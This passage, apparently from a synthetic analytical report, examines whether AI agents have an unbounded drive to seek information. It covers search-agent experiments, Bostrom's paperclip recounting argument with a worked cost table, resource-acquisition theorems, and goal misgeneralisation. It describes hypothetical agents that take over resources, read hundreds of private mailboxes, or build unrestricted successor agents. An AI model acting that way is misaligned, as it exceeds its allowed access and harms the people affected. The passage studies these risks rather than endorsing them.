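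Training a model to search did not solve the problem either. When the search tool had failed, Search-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, used all its actions on 45% of questions. On another 27% it answered from memory after one or two searches. This fits the explanation that agents keep searching because searches carry no penalty, although Zhang and colleagues did not compare Search-R1 with a version penalized for each search during training.

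These results fit poorly with a strong preference for information, because small changes could make some agents stop much too early. An agent that valued information for its own sake should have been more reluctant to stop. When its tool failed, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with it off. When the tool would have recovered after two failures, it still gave up before seeing a useful result on 47% of questions.

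The tests cannot rule out a weaker preference, because the unrelated passages still contained facts that might be new to the agent. The researchers never offered a choice between paying for such facts and paying for a blank page. A preference for the facts would suggest that the agent seeks information rather than searching out of habit.

The agents also still lacked the answer when their tool failed, so these tests show how they respond to a useless source, not whether they stop searching once they have the answer. Xie and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they identified when a model could first have answered correctly. But they did not record how sure the model was at that point, so an unnecessary search in their data could be a sensible check, a habit or a preference for more information.

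## Whether stopping undercuts the case for an unbounded information drive

Trained agents in grid and bandit tasks often stop searching once they have what they need. The language-model agents that kept querying a broken tool showed little sign of seeking information for its own sake. A sceptic can use these findings to argue against the information drive.

### The sceptical argument

In the five-by-five grid, training strengthened searching where it led to reward and weakened it where it no longer did, so the network learned to search when it was useful rather than all the time. If developers train capable systems in similar ways, those systems should also stop seeking information once it no longer helps.

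Theory and experiment both support the claim about what training strengthens, but the claim about what it weakens holds only if useless probes reduce reward. In many tasks for language-model agents, useless probes don't reduce reward, and those agents search more than they need to.

It is also hard to tell from behaviour which habit an agent has learned. "Search until you know where the goal is" and "search until a step earns 1 point" lead to the same moves on every training grid, because only the goal gives 1 point. The two habits would lead to different moves on a grid with a second, better goal.

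Even if the argument succeeds, it refutes less than it seems to, because an agent that plans can seek information on many occasions without any separate drive to do so. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a reference page on a forum about rationality and AI risk, gives the example of airline passengers, who buy tickets because they want to get somewhere, not because they have a drive to buy tickets.

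Omohundro and Bostrom predict that an agent will probe only when the information is useful enough to justify the effort. Learned stopping is evidence against a drive to gather information for its own sake, but it gives us little idea how often a capable agent with a large task will find information worth gathering.

### Amount, range and persistence

An information drive could be unbounded in amount (how much information the agent seeks within one task), range (how many different questions it pursues) or persistence (how long it keeps seeking information over its lifetime).

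Satiation limits how much an agent explores within each task, but not across tasks. An agent that makes at most six checks per task could still make 6,000 checks over 1,000 tasks, even if it stops at the right time on every one. The entropy bound likewise caps what an agent can learn about one fixed task, but not the number of tasks.

Whether an agent keeps seeking information depends mainly on whether what it has learned stays true, so experiments in which it finds a fixed goal and stays there cannot show what it would do over a long life in a changing world.

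Even a tendency that nearly all agents share can have a limit. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, compares shared subgoals to refuelling. Almost all drivers, whatever their destination, need to stop for fuel sometimes, and they drive on when the tank is full.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives a more formal example. An agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days. It can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one, but it must take the tenth if it gets that far. If we know nothing about the agent's preferences, the first prize has a 1/10 chance of being its favourite, so there is a 90% chance that it will wait on the first day. Most possible goals therefore favour waiting on the first day, but every agent eventually takes a prize and stops.

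Gallow obtained this kind of result by sampling an agent's desires at random and working out which choices those desires would make rational. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or leave more options for later. An agent with more options later also has more decisions that information could improve. But Gallow found no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, the heading under which Bostrom discusses information. Enhancement may leave more to chance, since an agent cannot easily predict what it will choose once it is more intelligent.

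In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) grants that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Something can be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it, let alone pursuing it regardless of what they must sacrifice. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, but the inference from usefulness to pursuit has the same gaps for information.

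Information can be useful but not worth what it takes to get, because an agent has alternatives. In an example from LessWrong, a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco is better than no ticket for someone who wants to get there, but it isn't worth buying if another seller charges $400. Gathering information likewise has to be better than everything else the agent could do, including acting immediately on what it already believes.

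Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He counts information as a form of power because it helps an agent achieve its goals, and he concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he proves that no general measure of power can rank every set of options, so in some situations we cannot predict an agent's choice without knowing its ultimate goals. Prediction becomes easier if the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

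Tarsney's model uses decision trees with a finite number of steps, so his results cannot show that an agent would seek power or information forever.

### Counting the paperclips again

Bostrom's argument for unlimited checking applies even to an agent with a modest goal and no craving for information. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and it has apparently done so. It may have miscounted, or one of the paperclips may not meet the specifications. Bostrom argues that the agent could use extra resources to test the result repeatedly, correcting any mistakes. Each test would add less expected utility than the one before, but the agent would keep testing and acquiring resources for more tests as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

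In his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explains why the doubt never disappears. Success is an empirical matter, and the agent has only uncertain evidence of it, so a sensible Bayesian agent never gives failure a probability of exactly zero. This passage is quoted in a summary of the book by IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology.

To see what this argument requires, suppose success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. The agent begins with a 1% chance of having failed. Each check finds half of the remaining mistakes and lets the agent correct them, so check number n raises the probability of success by

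0.01 / 2ⁿ.

The check is worthwhile only if this gain exceeds the penalty for checking. The sixth check adds about 0.00016 and the seventh about 0.00008, so if the penalty is 0.0001 per check, the agent stops after six.

| Cost per check | Checks before stopping | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 | 1 in 800 |
| 0.0001 | 6 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 0.00001 | 9 | 1 in 51,200 |
| One trillionth | 33 | About 1 in 860 billion |
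| 0 | Never stops | Approaches 0 |

If every check carries the same penalty, the agent keeps checking forever only when that penalty is zero. Dividing the penalty by ten adds only three or four checks, and even when it is a trillionth of the value of success, the agent stops after 33.

However, Bostrom suggests that further resources may take less and less to acquire. With mature technology, an agent could build and launch a single self-reproducing space probe and gradually acquire the resources of a large part of the universe. The agent might therefore go on improving its safeguards indefinitely, despite steeply declining returns.

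An agent can keep checking forever if the penalty for each check falls fast enough. Suppose the first check carries a penalty of 0.0001 and each later penalty is half the one before. Every check is then worth 50 times its penalty, so the agent never stops, and its total penalty never exceeds 0.0002.

Discounting does not necessarily change this. Bostrom notes that an agent that cares less about the distant future gives less weight both to the resources a future probe would gather and to the resources spent sending it. The discount factor shrinks both by roughly the same proportion, so expansion can remain worthwhile. AIXI stops exploring because the chance of success keeps falling while the reward it gives up by trying does not, whereas Bostrom's paperclip agent gives up no reward.

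When an agent decides whether to check again, it weighs only the loss of things it values. Checking may use a great deal of electricity, land or other people's time, but an agent that cares only about 32 paperclips loses nothing it values by using them. A narrow goal can therefore make endless checking more likely. If the agent also had another task, and lost 0.001 each time a check delayed that task, it would stop after three checks.

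Gallow objects to the common assumption that most things would have low costs for a superintelligence. A cost is something the agent does not want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about its desires. This objection is fair when we know nothing about those desires. It has less force against the paperclip example, because Bostrom specifies the desires and makes his claim conditional on there being no relevant costs.

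The other assumption is that checks keep working. Recounting with the same camera cannot reveal a fault in the camera. If each new check must be more thorough and takes twice the resources of the last, starting at 0.00001, the agent stops after five checks instead of nine. On Bostrom's view, this difficulty is also a reason to build better instruments. Whether the agent then stops sooner or starts a larger project depends on how fast the resources needed for each check grow compared with the resources it has.

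### Limits on scale and time

Gallow gives an example of a goal that seems to leave no room for such projects. The agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It does not need to improve its own intelligence, develop advanced technology or hoard resources, and doing so would be irrational because it would delay the delivery. He uses the example only to show that such goals exist, and grants that it does not refute a claim about what most agents are likely to do.

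The example explains why the agent would not gather resources before the delivery, but not why it would stop afterwards. Having apparently delivered the milk, the agent could check that the carton went to the right house and contained milk. If it discovered a mistake, it could still deliver another quart, and the sooner it did so the better. With nothing else to do, it is in the same position as the agent with 32 paperclips.

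A deadline removes most of the reason to keep seeking information after it passes. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, no correction after that time can count as success, so further information about the delivery can't improve any decision and has no value. The same holds for an order to make a million paperclips today.

A defender of Bostrom could reply that a very capable agent might do a great deal before the deadline, so a time limit restricts how long it searches more reliably than how much it does. This is a better reply than saying that a strict Bayesian would also doubt its clock. If there is one chance in a million that the deadline has not passed, the value of the first check falls from 0.005 to 0.000000005, which any ordinary penalty for checking outweighs.

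An agent may also have reason to avoid excessive checking if its goal repeats. Suppose an agent must make exactly ten million paperclips every year. Taking over the planet to recount this year's paperclips could provoke human resistance or cause an unforeseen disaster, either of which could prevent production in later years. If success in each of the next ten years is worth 1, and a large check has a one in a million chance of ruining all ten, the expected loss per check is 0.00001. With the same doubts as before, the agent would make nine such checks and then stop.

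This reply depends on checks being dangerous. Small, quiet checks might carry almost no risk, and large ones would be less dangerous for an agent that nobody could resist. A repeating goal also gives the agent a continuing reason to watch for threats to next year's production. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about a small volume of space, such as its home planet, could use outside resources to work out how to use that space better and to build stronger defences around it. So the agent with the yearly quota may stop recounting old paperclips but keep gathering information indefinitely.

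In *Superintelligence 12*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Grace (2014) suggests that several kinds of preferences, including risk-averse ones, might not lead to such expansion. Short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve make long-term investments in infrastructure or intelligence less valuable than working directly on the task.

Short horizons help for the same reason as deadlines. Goals that need few resources help less, because the paperclip agent has already finished its task when the checking begins. Risk aversion makes no difference to checks that use no resources in this example, because the only outcomes are success and failure, and any agent that prefers success also prefers a higher chance of it.

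Designers could also let the agent accept any number of paperclips within a range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million. According to the IEET summary, Bostrom answers that the agent still cannot be certain that the number lies within the range. A wider range may reduce the agent's initial doubt but does not eliminate it.

Another option is to require only a certain probability of success. If the agent in the example needs to be 95% sure, it is already sure enough before making any checks. If it needs to be 99.99% sure, it makes seven checks and gains nothing from an eighth. This removes the reason for endless checking. Bostrom objects that the agent might reach 95% by a method that people would not find sensible.

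Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a concrete version of this worry. An agent that accepts any sufficiently good plan might build a second powerful agent to pursue the goal, because that would be an effective way to meet the target. The second agent might not have the same limit. So even though a threshold makes further information unnecessary, the first agent could still choose a plan that gathers far more than it needs.

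A LessWrong page describes low-impact agents, which are penalized for side effects, as an exception to instrumental convergence if they can also complete their tasks within a limited space and time and with limited effort. Such agents would probably acquire only the resources they needed. The page adds that developers would have to build in these properties deliberately, and that the ordinary incentives would return if the developers failed.

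### When acquiring resources pays

The paperclip agent acquires resources to gather information. Some of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's results on when acquiring resources is worthwhile concern a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region of their model world that produces new resources and leaves the agent with at least as much as it started with. Building solar panels could be one, because the panels take energy to build but later generate at least that much.

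If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with its best plan elsewhere, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region, though others may not. If those resources also let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes some. This is still true if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

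Their example is a world made of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, which destroys the bit, or use a unit to change a 0 to a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions. Suppose there are 100 bits in a region that doesn't count toward this goal and at least 100 zeros elsewhere. Every optimal plan then burns all 100 bits, or all but one.

Now suppose only ten bits elsewhere are zeros and the rest are already 1s. The agent needs just ten units of energy. Burning ten bits would satisfy its goal as well as burning all 100, so it has no reason to prefer either. Satiation has the same weakness when information is free and useless, because the agent neither gains nor loses by continuing.

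Information also differs from resources in how much a second source adds. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful energy elsewhere in the solar system would not by itself protect Earth, because an agent could use energy from both places. But once an agent has learned a fact from one source, a second source for that fact is useful only if some doubt remains. The case for acquiring ever more resources therefore does not automatically carry over to information.

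The theorems do not cover information, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention that the model could be extended to agents with limited computing power, which might share an incentive to learn logical truths that are hard to compute. There is no end to such truths, although only some could affect an agent's decisions.

The model doesn't show that an agent would acquire resources endlessly either. Every plan must end with the agent halting in all regions, and only the final state of the world counts. The theorems do show that an agent may strip a region before it halts, which could be disastrous for anyone living there.

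### Whether learned stopping carries over

Most of the trained agents in this report worked on tasks with a fixed hidden fact, a clear sign of success and a known length. An agent that maintains software or monitors a supply chain has none of these. New faults appear, suppliers change, and each repair can raise further questions, so the agent's uncertainty may never be fully resolved.

Suppose an agent maintains a service that develops an unnoticed fault with probability 1% each day. A fault causes a loss of 1 per day until the next check, which finds and repairs it. If each check adds a loss of 0.5, checking every ten days minimizes the average loss. If each check adds only 0.05, checking every three days is best. The agent has good reason to keep checking for as long as the service exists, even though each check is small and the agent is right to stop after it.

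A search can also do harm even if it is limited. Suppose an agent needs a document that is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 private mailboxes, and finding it is worth 1. The agent opens them one at a time and stops as soon as it finds the document, just as the agent in the grid stops at the goal. On average it opens about 500, so it typically reads the private correspondence of hundreds of people before it stops. The search is worthwhile to the agent unless it assigns a penalty of at least about 0.002 to each mailbox it opens.

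The search also becomes more attractive as it continues without success, because the chance that the next mailbox contains the document rises from 1 in 1,000 at the start to 1 in 100 after 900 failures. Learned stopping offers no protection, because the agent has not yet found what it needs. Protection would have to come from a limit on access or from a goal that gives enough weight to privacy.

Whether an agent would at least stop once it had the document depends on what it learned in training. Goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent performs well in training but pursues a different goal in a new environment, is a reason to doubt that it would. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In an environment with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, and destroyed the forest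 in a new environment.

Information, like the keys, usually helps an agent earn reward during training. An agent might therefore learn to value information for its own sake and keep gathering it where it is plentiful and no longer useful. The tree example resembles a search agent that trained where searching had no downside and later works where it does. These are only analogies, since neither experiment tested whether agents seek information.

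Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about more capable systems from such examples. He argues that misgeneralisation becomes less likely as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments, and he notes that many known examples involve very simple agents. A language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests. When he suggested this to GPT-4o, it rejected the idea because the game gave points for opening chests.

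However, an agent that can explain a mistake may still make it. Most of the agents with a broken search tool failed on a much more ordinary version of the problem, even though copies of them recognised that the results were useless. Thorstad's argument is stronger against the idea that a capable system would mistake information for its final goal than against the idea that it would keep searching out of habit.

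LessWrong suggests that human curiosity became separate from any calculation of usefulness because our ancestors learned through reinforcement for a long time before they could plan. Developers usually train language-model agents on large amounts of text before rewarding them for completing tasks, so the models can already reason about the use of information when the rewards begin. This weakens the analogy with human evolution, but it does not rule out that the later training creates a habit of seeking information that is separate from this reasoning.

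There is also evidence that learned stopping can carry over to new tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent stopped trying new combinations in an unfamiliar task once it had found one that worked, and recent language models have completed new puzzle games with few wasted moves. Both cases had clear signs of success, so they are better evidence about bounded tasks than about long projects. However, networks trained with one lifetime length did not adjust well to another. Some searched too little when they had more time, so poor transfer does not always lead to excessive searching.

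In open-ended work, persistence alone doesn't show that an agent has a bad habit, because never stopping its checks may be optimal. The agent that maintains the service should lengthen its interval from three days to ten when a check becomes ten times more costly. If the faults stop and it has enough evidence that they won't return, it should stop checking. An agent that kept checking every three days in both cases would be following a habit, even if that schedule had once been optimal.
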